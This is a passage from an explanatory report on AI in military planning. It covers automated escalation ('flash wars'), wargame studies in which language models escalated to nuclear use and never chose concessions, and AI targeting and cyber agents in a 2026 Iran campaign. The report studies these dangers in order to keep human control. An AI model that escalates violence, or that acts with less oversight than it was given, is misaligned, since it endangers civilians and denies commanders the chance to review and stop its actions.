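The enemy has the same reasons to hurry. Suppose each side takes 5 minutes to plan and 20 to approve the plan, and each side's new dispositions make the other's plan useless. The coalition moves, the enemy responds 25 minutes later, and the coalition responds 25 minutes after that. Each side's plan is therefore valid for 25 minutes out of every 50.

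If the enemy drops its approvals, it responds in 5 minutes. The coalition's plan is then valid for 5 minutes out of every 30, and the enemy's for 25. If the coalition drops its approvals too, each side's plan is valid for 5 minutes out of every 10, which is half the time, as it was at the start. But now nobody reviews the plans, and each side changes its dispositions 144 times a day instead of about 29.

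Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gains by dropping human approval whatever the other does, but if both drop it, they lose their reviews and neither gains an advantage over the other. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that competitive pressure could make handing control to machines seem necessary, even though people might then be unable to manage escalation and would find it harder to end the war. Some Chinese scholars call the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar".

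Two planners can also make a conflict more violent without anyone intending it. Suppose the coalition's software moves fighters north to protect the minesweepers. The enemy's software classifies the move as preparation for an attack, so it disperses launchers and switches on their radars. The coalition's software treats active radars as a sign that a launch is close and assigns drones to destroy them. Each response makes sense given what that side's software can observe. The whole exchange takes 15 minutes, so an officer whose review takes 20 minutes would still be reviewing the fighters' move when it ended.

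*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls conflicts of this kind "flash wars". The name recalls the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes as automated traders reacted to one another's sales, then recovered most of the loss in under an hour. A five-second automatic halt in a futures market helped stop the fall, and exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades.

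Unlike a stock market, war has no exchange that can halt both sides at once, and nobody can cancel a sinking as an exchange can cancel a trade. Rival forces also hide from each other, while traders all see the same prices, so a military planner may respond to something that never happened. But physical limits slow war more than trading, because ships take days to cross an ocean and ammunition runs out. A flash war is therefore most plausible where weapons are already in range or where the attack travels through a network.

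A separate study of technology and deterrence, by the American research institute RAND for the US Air Force, gives another reason for caution. It found that a single technology typically enables a failure of deterrence rather than causing it. Fast planners might then turn a crisis into a war more easily, but the crisis would usually have other causes. The danger is greatest, according to the study, where several technologies combine to worsen familiar problems. Fast planners working with fast missiles and unreliable sensors would be one such combination.

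### Evidence from wargames

The most direct evidence on speed comes from a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems, described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020). The players set their systems to different degrees of autonomy to signal resolve, and the speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially de-escalatory ones. They call their work exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible but not how often it would happen.

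Later researchers replaced the players with language models. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had off-the-shelf models run invented nations in simulated crises and scored how far they escalated over time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and that in rare cases an arms race ended in the use of nuclear weapons.

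Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say only that the models can be more aggressive and that their responses shift when the scenario changes. Developers have long since replaced the models in both studies, so the results are more useful as history than as a guide to current systems.

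Payne's 2026 experiment used newer models and longer contests. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. Both sides chose actions at the same time from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts upwards. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

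Payne also built in accidents, which occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one. Only the side that had the accident was told about it. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent of the games, and accidents produced two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Two automated planners would create a similar danger, because each would have information about the other's actions but not about whether anyone intended them.

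GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games in open-ended scenarios and in all of its games in scenarios with a deadline. A developer who had tested it only without time limits would have thought it restrained. However, Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, got a different result. The two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had AI players run two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own goals and described their moves freely, and they avoided war. They avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side received an explicit objective to settle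 the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell whether escalation comes from the models or from how researchers design the games.

If the objective turns out to be the cause, that would be little comfort to a headquarters, because planning software always has an objective, supplied by the commander's intent. In this respect, the version of the game that ended in nuclear use is the closest to how a military would use the software.

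Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, used single questions instead of contests so that they could ask far more of them. They wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. Every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, far below the rates in Payne's games. The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to know what caused the gap, but one difference is that a model facing a single decision has no losing position to escape and no opponent who keeps raising the stakes.

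The choice also depended on the country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, the nuclear share was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues warn against calling this bias, because real states have different nuclear policies. Changing the language seems neutral but can matter too. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same final move in a fictional conflict and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

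The most troubling result for replanning in Jensen and colleagues' study is that the models answered inconsistently. The researchers asked each model every question five times, changing only the order of the options. All five answers matched on just 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

Software that replans every 5 minutes solves much the same problem twelve times an hour. If each pass independently had a 1 per cent chance of proposing a dangerous escalation, the chance of at least one such proposal would be 11 per cent after an hour and 94 per cent after a day. Successive passes would use similar data, so they wouldn't really be independent, and the true figures could be much lower. But a small risk of a bad plan matters more when the software replans often and units act on each plan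 at once.

### What the games leave out

Few of these experiments test speed. Payne's models moved in turns and Jensen and colleagues' models answered single questions, so deciding sooner gave them no advantage. Most of the language-model studies also put the software in a national leader's role. Campaign software would more often reassign a drone or move an escort ship, and it might escalate a war through a choice that nobody had listed as escalation.

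A real headquarters has staff officers, lawyers and allied governments, any of whom can question a recommendation or ask for more information. They might stop a reckless proposal, or trust the software and pass the proposal on. Games between models don't test which they would do. Jensen and colleagues add that a system with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the plain models they tested, and they want independent tests of each such system.

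Researchers also have little to check the results against. No two nuclear-armed opponents have fought a nuclear war, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers to their scenarios. League and Dawson point out that running one model a thousand times measures that model precisely but doesn't show whether its choices are realistic. Historical cases can also mislead, because a model may repeat its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

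They propose a few hundred runs of one scenario with one fixed version of a model, varying whether the model receives a goal and whether it picks moves from a list. That could settle what causes the escalation in these games. To measure the disadvantages of requiring human approval and what it prevents, researchers would have to run timed games between two planners, once with a 20-minute human review and once without.

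## How much of a campaign do machines plan and run today?

Software now does part of the work at almost every step of an American air campaign, but people still choose the targets and order the attacks, according to the officers in charge. The best-documented example is the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury. Officers speaking on the record have described the software's work there in general terms and mostly avoided naming products. Reports that name the products and describe a larger role for them rely heavily on unnamed sources.

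### Months of human planning

The Department of War's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, the transcript of a briefing on 2 March, shows how much people had decided before the attack began. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the attack followed months, and in some cases years, of deliberate planning against the targets. In the 30 days before it, the armed forces moved thousands of troops, hundreds of fighters and dozens of tanker aircraft into position.

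President Trump gave the final order at 15:38 Washington time on 27 February and added "No aborts." Pilots rehearsed their missions one last time. An Israeli operation triggered the attack, which began at 01:15, less than ten hours after the order. US forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One approval covered a day of attacks, but staffs had worked on the plan for months.

AI may have contributed to that preparation. The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by Mint, reports that Israeli intelligence services had watched Tehran through hacked traffic cameras for years and increasingly relied on AI to sort through intercepted conversations. But this work was slow and done long before the campaign, and people had time to check it.

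### Targets per day

US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, published running totals of the targets it struck, which give a rough daily pace. WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours* reports the total for the first two days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, gave the total for just under 100 hours in a statement that Israel National News quoted. The last two rows of the table below come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) and a CENTCOM update of 6 April.

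| Time since the start | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | over 1,250 | 250 |
| Just under 100 hours | nearly 2,000 | 350 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 450 |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | 280 |

Singh's *How AI is reshaping modern warfare as US strikes targets* cites a similar early figure from the Financial Times of more than 2,000 targets in four days. These totals are rounded, so the daily averages are approximate, but the first day was clearly about four times as busy as the second. A prepared target list and forces already in position explain that difference better than software finding targets during the day, because the software would have been just as fast on the second day.

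Later in the war, the software could apparently process far more targets than US forces could strike. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject, said the main US targeting system could process about 1,000 targets a day before its developers added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. She said US forces struck about 340 a day on average, less than a tenth of the system's new capacity. If Manson's figures are right, strikes were limited by something other than finding targets, such as the number of aircraft, the supply of munitions or the time people needed for approvals.

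The most relevant number for replanning is the share of dynamic targets, which nobody had scheduled. Caine later said that 4,000 of the more than 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to the website of Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base. That is roughly 30 per cent, or about 105 a day. The other 9,000 or so presumably went through deliberate planning. According to Free Press Journal, Caine said that forces "immediately addressed" the dynamic targets through rapid command-and-control systems. "Immediately" could mean two minutes or two hours, so we can't tell from this how closely anyone checked the targets.

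### What the Maven Smart System did

This targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage. In Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), an AI specialist at CSIS described the current version as "essentially an overlay". It combines satellite images, sensor readings and reports on enemy and friendly forces in one picture, and officers can question it in ordinary language. More than 20,000 people in 35 military organizations were using it by May 2025, and Singh reports that researchers estimate the number of American users may since have reached 50,000.

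Captain Timothy Hawkins, a Central Command spokesman, gave the fullest on-record description of AI in the Iran campaign in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026). He said AI does the first screening of incoming data and generates "points of interest", which frees analysts for verification and harder analysis. He said the tools do not make targeting decisions, and he declined to name them. Cooper similarly said in a video on 11 March that people will always decide what to shoot, what not to shoot and when, while AI can reduce work that took hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

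Anonymous sources familiar with the operations told Manson that Maven was among those tools. They also said Anthropic's Claude was running on Maven and had become central to the operations. Just before the war, though, the government had ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays two more detailed accounts. The Washington Post reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian reported that it also recommends weapons, based on stocks and on how well each has worked against similar targets, and uses automated reasoning to assess the legal grounds for a strike.

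These accounts do not contradict Hawkins, since all of them leave the decision to people, but they differ over how much is left to decide. An analyst who receives a point of interest still has to find out what is there and whether it matters, while a commander who receives coordinates, a rank, a weapon and a legal assessment has a nearly finished strike to accept or reject. Manson described an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of such a system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept". The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Newsmax on how Maven performed in the war, so outsiders cannot yet tell which description fits most of the 13,000 targets.

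### Before the strike: finding, ranking and matching

AI has changed target-finding more than any other part of a campaign. Human analysts can examine at most 4 per cent of the intelligence that the armed forces typically collect, officers told the Wall Street Journal. Software can search the rest, for example to find every missile launcher near a hospital, and can send an alert when someone photographs a particular base. Singh quotes the missile specialist Fabian Hoffmann, who thinks image recognition may have helped US and Israeli forces find launchers in drone footage. This is uncertain because neither government has explained exactly how it used AI.

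In a series of exercises using Palantir's software, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the output of a targeting staff that had numbered more than 2,000 in Iraq. Emelia Probasco of CSET, who studied the exercises, warned the Journal about handing decisions to AI and said the military had invested too little in safeguards. An exercise has no enemy who moves large numbers of patients or hides launchers in warehouses, so the comparison measures output better than accuracy.

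As AI finds more targets, ranking them becomes more important. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads digital transformation at NATO, told the Journal that the number of targets AI can nominate is "just skyrocketing", and that analysts now sift through large numbers of them instead of searching for a few. Software then proposes an order of priority and a weapon for each target. In a video that Newsmax describes, a Pentagon official showed Maven turning a detected threat into a targeting task, assessing which aircraft or weapons were available and presenting a commander with options.

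### Courses of action and orders

The same technology can draft plans for more than one strike. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which relays a Wired article, describes a demonstration in which an analyst asks a chatbot about unusual enemy activity. The chatbot suggests the activity may come from an armoured battalion, and the analyst can send a drone for more pictures. The chatbot drafts three courses of action: an airstrike, long-range artillery or a ground team. The software works out routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam the enemy's radios only after a commander approves one of the three.

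In that demonstration, the commander's approval comes in the middle of the planning. The commander chooses between an airstrike and a ground team, while the software fills in details that a staff officer would once have worked out and questioned. Such demonstrations show what the product can do, but not that Central Command used it this way in Iran.

Thunderforge is the most advanced programme for planning at the operational level. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, runs it with the company Scale AI. *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of a Breaking Defense article, reports that US commands for the Pacific and Europe use it for planning and simulation. Setting up a simulated scenario usually takes specialists weeks of coding, but AI agents can do it in hours. In independent tests by a research organization that the summary does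 not name, planning teams finished mission analysis 36 per cent faster, with results at least as good as those of control groups.

The figure needs some caution. Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a page the company sponsored to promote its own e-book, also uses it, claiming that AI shortens "strategic and operational planning time" by 36 per cent. But the test reportedly measured mission analysis, the second of seven steps in the American planning method. If that step took a fifth of the planning time, a 36 per cent cut would shorten the whole process by only about 7 per cent.

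Software is also taking on the work of tracing how one change affects the rest of a plan. The Wall Street Journal describes planning sessions of around 40 specialists, each of whom has to revise their own part when someone else's changes. If intelligence officers move a bombing target further away, for example, the force may need different aircraft, which then changes the crews, fuel and flight plans. AI can work through these changes almost instantly, which would be very useful for replanning during a war. However, the Journal presents this as a general ability of the technology, not as something that happened over Iran.

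An American headquarters can have a target list within seconds, but the daily order that sends out most of the aircraft still seems to take three days to write. In a 2026 study of military uses of AI beyond targeting, CSET proposes using AI in the air tasking cycle, which it says would let the military reconsider its decades-old 72-hour planning period. It makes a similar proposal for resupplying artillery units with ammunition. The main obstacle in both cases is data, because much of what the software would need is in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. CSET expects this to be harder to solve than writing the software.

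Information reaches crews much faster than orders do. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, who credited AI with cutting the time it takes to send threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. Hardly anyone could read and approve a message in two seconds, so software probably forwards at least some of these warnings by itself. Few people would object, since a pilot who gets a false warning can usually just make an unnecessary detour. But a warning can also lead a crew to change course or attack a radar, which can alter a mission before headquarters has discussed it.

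### Striking and assessing the damage

According to the official account, people decided to strike in Iran. Caine described crews loading weapons and flying the missions, ships launching cruise missiles and ground forces firing long-range weapons. Brennan adds that Lattice, a system from the American company Anduril, combined sensor data to support "autonomous operations". That phrase could cover anything from a drone flying its own route to one choosing what to attack, so it does not show that machines selected targets. At a Pentagon briefing during the later ceasefire, Cooper repeated that "humans are always in the loop" (The Morung Express, *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*).

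After a strike, Maven can compare pictures, radar and heat readings and list possible conclusions about the damage, according to Singh's account of the Financial Times report. The results help staffs revise the next list of targets, so a mistake about what was destroyed can lead to an unnecessary attack the next day. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that whether anyone checks the results afterwards matters more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. O'Connor notes that in late November the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the bombing of a school in Minab on the war's first day.

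Software contributed far less to deciding what the campaign was for. Cooper says his forces met their military objectives in under 40 days. But in July he reportedly told the White House that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking US forces and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argued to O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for progress towards victory. The outcome shows that rapid targeting is far from planning a campaign, in which someone has to work out how destroying the targets will achieve the aim. It doesn't prove that the targeting software failed, because the software was designed to supply targets.

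### Agent Network

The Pentagon is now trying to connect more of these functions. The Department of War strategy that Hegseth issued in January called for seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, is meant to extend from campaign planning to the kill chain. Another, Swarm Forge, tests new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a third, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up simulation. Each project had six months to give its first demonstration. Under the strategy, military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems also risk a funding review.

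The department launched Agent Network on 25 June, two weeks before that deadline (MeriTalk, *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*). Its first users would apply it to military decision-making and "predictive targeting". Its partners are the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, but not Central Command, which fought the Iran war.

According to the Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The department promises testing and oversight throughout development, but the announcement contains no results.

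The announcement also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If the department keeps to this limit, it rules out the most alarming use of such a system, but a campaign includes many other decisions. An agent could move a surveillance drone, decide which of 50 developments deserved a commander's attention, or reduce 20 courses of action to three, all without selecting or striking a target. Tadross and Jonker of Scale AI describe a separate design in which one sensor detects something unusual and the software at once directs a better sensor to look at it. They present this as a way to find threats sooner, and it probably is, but it also means that software has already changed what the force is doing before anyone has read a plan.

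MeriTalk describes people in "supervisory roles", which could mean an officer who approves each option or one who only watches. The difference between what the January strategy calls for and what the June announcement permits therefore remains unresolved. The department could use software that drafts every step and waits for approval, or software that carries out everything except the strike.

### A command for autonomous weapons

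Plans for machines to carry out such orders are also growing. On 30 September, Hegseth announced that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin limited operations on 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

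The command did not exist in early December 2026, and fully creating it requires a law from Congress. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's mission, as the memo describes it, is mainly to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems and integrate them into the force. Vincent's report contains nothing about software that plans campaigns. Still, a force with many more drones would have fewer crews who could object to a plan.

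### Army cyber agents

In cyber operations, planning and execution are hard to separate even in principle. Software moving through an unfamiliar computer network can map it only as it goes, so it has to choose each step based on what it found in the last one. No complete plan exists for a commander to read beforehand, but a person can approve the aim, the limits and perhaps the riskiest steps.

US Army Cyber Command has been training AI agents since April for work that includes securing, defending and attacking networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October that all of their work currently has a human in the loop (MeriTalk, 2026). His staff check the agents' work, retrain them and decide which tasks they might later do alone. According to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*, the agents practised in an isolated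 test environment before working on the Army's own network, and Eubank said none had yet strayed. He framed the question of which actions they may take alone as whether humans are "ready to let the agent actually take action".

The Army has started to accept standing approvals for cyber defence, in which a human operator sets limits and the machine responds within them. Project Griffin, for which the Army planned to choose two companies in October, is meant to detect intruders and respond to them in this way. The reason is again the opponent's speed. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked what response would be possible if thousands of autonomous attacks arrived at once. A mistake could still do damage, for example by cutting off a healthy part of the network during an operation, but the Army owns the network and can usually restore it.

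An attack carries more risk for outsiders. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), relaying an investigation by The Intercept, describes a programme to build agents mainly for offensive missions. According to the programme's web page, the software must work "with minimal human oversight", though operators could set in advance what and where it should attack. Experts told The Intercept that such agents might pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a military one. It is not known whether the programme has produced a working tool. Eubank's statement about current practice may therefore be accurate even though the Army is looking for software that would need much less supervision.

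### Israel, Ukraine, Russia and China

Israel has used AI in its wars since at least October 2023, including the systems Gospel and Lavender, which recommend targets. Colonel Yishai Kohn, a planning official at its defence ministry, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest immediate effect is in intelligence. He said many possible missions never took place because too few people were available to assess the information. By his account, AI has added missions as well as speeding up existing ones, which gives commanders more to approve. Israel and the United States have both declined to discuss exactly how they used AI against Iran.

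In Ukraine, both sides use software mainly to connect what sensors detect with the units that can act on it. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor* describes Russia's version, a system called Svod. It appears to combine data from drones, reconnaissance and battlefield reports into one picture for commanders and forward units. The analyst Kateryna Bondar calls it less centralized than the networks that Western armed forces have tried to build. Russia reportedly introduced it partly because its officers had been making decisions too slowly in individual engagements. Svod therefore speeds up battles at the tactical level, and the paper's description of it does not mention campaign planning.

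Ukraine is also relying more on AI, with American help, according to the Journal. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that the Minab bombing exposed a danger already familiar from semi-autonomous warfare (*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026).

American systems are also spreading to allies. NATO began adopting Maven in 2025, and its members use AI to search millions of square miles of sea for tankers carrying Russian oil illegally. Brennan writes that Central Command reportedly used a similar tool to help Saudi Arabia develop targets in Yemen, and that it has announced a joint AI task force with the United Arab Emirates.

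China is much harder to judge because its forces have not used such software in a war, which leaves nothing to compare with the American combat record. Task & Purpose, an American military news site, claims in a picture caption that China and Russia have "no qualms" about replacing people with AI. That claim is only about their willingness to do so, and what is known of Svod does not support it for Russia.

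### Where a person still decides

The table shows what software does at each step in US practice in late 2026, as far as official statements and press reports allow.

| Function | Software's role | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Proposes | Analysts verify what it finds |
| Ranking them | Proposes, according to unnamed sources | Commanders can change the order |
| Matching weapons | Proposes, according to press reports | Staff or commanders choose |
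| Drafting courses of action | Proposes, at some headquarters | A commander selects one |
| Issuing tasks | Prepares details; probably sends some threat warnings itself | Commanders issue the orders to attack |
| Striking | Guides weapons and aircraft | Commanders and crews decide to attack |
| Assessing damage | Proposes conclusions | Analysts judge them and revise the target list |

According to the official account, an attack on Iran therefore still involved at least two human decisions, one to accept the target and one to order the strike. For the opening wave, the president also approved the whole operation. Software did not choose the aims of the campaign, and there is no public evidence that it launched an attack by itself.

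Ranking is the weakest of these links, because it can determine which targets people never review without anyone realizing it. Suppose software proposes 5,000 targets in a day and the force can strike 340. A commander might carefully examine the first 500 and reject 160 of them. The other 4,500 would go unexamined, and a missile launcher ranked 600th would survive to fire at a tanker. Cooper's assurance that people decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot" would be true only of the 500 targets the commander saw.

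## How long does a person have to step in?

Even a target that a commander does see may appear on the screen too late for anyone to stop the attack. The intervention window is the time between a machine's decision becoming visible to a person and its effect becoming irreversible. Within that time, the person has to notice the decision, understand it, decide what to do and transmit an order, and the unit has to obey. Intervention works only if

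W > n + u + d + t + o

where W is the length of the window and the letters on the right are the times these five steps take.

Suppose that at 06:00 on day two, the coalition's software assigns an attack drone to a warehouse in the port town. The drone is 18 minutes from releasing its bomb. An officer who is watching forty other tasks notices the assignment after 4 minutes. She spends 6 minutes studying the footage, which shows families on the quay, and 5 more consulting a lawyer and deciding to cancel. Sending the order takes 1 minute, and the drone takes another to break off. That makes 17 minutes, so the drone turns back with a minute to spare. If the drone had started 8 minutes from release, it would have dropped the bomb while she was still studying the footage.

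Faster communications would not have helped much, because the officer needed 15 minutes before she had an order to send. Software could save more time by sounding an alarm whenever it assigns a weapon to a town, and by showing the footage beside the task. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) similarly want the means of intervening to be "functionally immediate" and warnings to come early enough for a person to respond before the harm occurs. They accept that human judgment will cause some delay.

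An officer's time to step in starts when the software displays a task and ends when the action can no longer be stopped. An artillery shell can't turn back, so the officer can stop it only before the gun fires. A headquarters could give officers more time by displaying each task an hour ahead. But the software would go on replanning during that hour, so an officer might study an attack that never takes place.

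Giving someone a decision without enough time to make it can be worse than not giving it to them at all. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) compares this with a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver never really had control but takes the blame for the crash, a position known as a "moral crumple zone". An officer who is formally on the loop but has 8 minutes for a 17-minute job would be in the same position.

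### Eighty-six seconds per target

The best-known estimate of review time is based on the first day of the Iran war. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in 24 hours leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision (86,400 seconds divided by 1,000). Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small", but gave no figure.

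The 86-second figure applies only if one reviewer takes the targets one after another, around the clock. Twenty teams working in parallel would have twenty times as long for each target, or about 29 minutes. Calculating the review time therefore requires the number of teams as well as the number of strikes.

The first day was also unusually busy. According to Al-Monitor (2026), CSIS found that the American campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. At that rate, a single reviewer would have 3 to 5 minutes per target. Israel's 2024 campaign against Hezbollah in Lebanon slowed even more sharply. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, reports that the Israeli military announced hitting 1,600 targets in the first 24 hours and 280 later that week.

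A bigger problem with the figure is that staffs had prepared many of the first day's targets months or years earlier. The 86 seconds therefore describe the pace of the attacks, and people could have spent far longer checking each target.

But the preparation could also have been short. In an interview quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, compared the campaign with the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He said that 50 to 100 people took six months to prepare about 1,000 targets for that invasion, while one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks this time. That person would have had about 10 minutes per target without sleeping, or 5 minutes working twelve-hour days. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and other people may have checked the targets afterwards. But if he is right, software can shorten the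 preparation as well as the attack.

Long preparation doesn't guarantee a good check either. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that wasn't linked to the official targeting database. Others reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

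Speed still seems to have contributed to the error just before the strike. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* reports that, according to officials, the pace of the first day left less time to complete checks before approval. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that commanders set aside the targeting software's alerts about old information so they could move quickly. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but if they are accurate, reviewers had years to find the mistake, and the rush then removed one of the last chances to correct it.

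### When a hundred targets appear at once

An average over all targets is even less useful for targets that nobody prepared in advance. Suppose 900 of a day's 1,000 targets come from an old list and need only a quick confirmation. The other 100 are new and need a 30-minute review each. With four review teams, the headquarters needs 100 × 30 ÷ 4 = 750 minutes, or 12.5 hours, to review the new targets.

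If all 100 targets appear at 06:00, perhaps because the enemy has scattered its launchers overnight, the teams finish reviewing them at 18:30. If each launcher stays in place for only an hour, the teams can review only eight in time. The coalition then has to let the other 92 go or attack them without a full review. Even a 3-minute look at each of the 100 would take the teams 75 minutes, which is longer than the launchers stay in place.

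If the same 100 targets appeared evenly over 24 hours, about four would come up each hour. The teams can review eight an hour, so almost no queue would form. Teams with plenty of capacity for the day could therefore still fall far behind if the targets all appeared in one hour. To review all 100 within that hour, the headquarters would need 50 teams, most of them idle for the rest of the day.

The numbers are invented, but 100 is close to the roughly 105 dynamic targets a day that General Caine's figures for the Iran war imply. Those figures don't show how closely together in time the targets came up. Software may also cause targets to bunch up, for example by searching a new batch of satellite images and proposing dozens of targets at once.

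### Stopping a campaign

Calling off a single strike usually has minor consequences. The crew flies home, and the target may escape. A campaign is harder to stop because its forces depend on one another. According to The Standard's *'No aborts. Good luck'*, the attack on Iran began with cyber and space operations to disrupt the country's ability to see and communicate. More than 100 aircraft, including fighters, bombers, tankers and electronic-attack planes, then formed "a single synchronized wave". Cancelling only the tankers could have left fighters short of fuel over Iran, and cancelling only the electronic-attack planes could have exposed the bombers to working radars.

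A late recall also keeps aircraft unavailable for longer when the target is far away. The Sentinel's *US Strikes 1,000+ Iran Targets in Operation Epic Fury* reports that B-2 bombers flew a 37-hour round trip from the United States. A commander who recalled them near the end of the outward flight would still have had to get them home, and could not have used them for another mission in the meantime.

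In the strait example, a halt can endanger the side that orders it. At 14:00 on day three, the minesweepers are 15 kilometres into the channel, and aircraft overhead are attacking any launcher that could hit them. The commander then learns that the software has been choosing targets from an outdated map of the coast. If the commander stops everything at once, the aircraft leave and the minesweepers are unprotected for the 90 minutes they need to get out at 10 kilometres an hour. The aircraft could stay to cover them, but would keep attacking targets chosen from the outdated map during that time. The staff would need a separate plan for stopping safely, which they might not have.

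A veto therefore tends to do more harm as execution proceeds. The evening before day one, the commander could cancel the operation and lose little more than some fuel and the staff's work. By day two the enemy knows an attack is under way and has dispersed. By day five tankers full of oil are in the channel. The harm can also shrink again, for instance once the minesweepers have finished and left the water, so the end of a phase is a good time to stop. A commander should weigh only the dangers still ahead, not the effort already spent, although that effort can easily feel like a reason to continue.

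### Smaller ways to intervene

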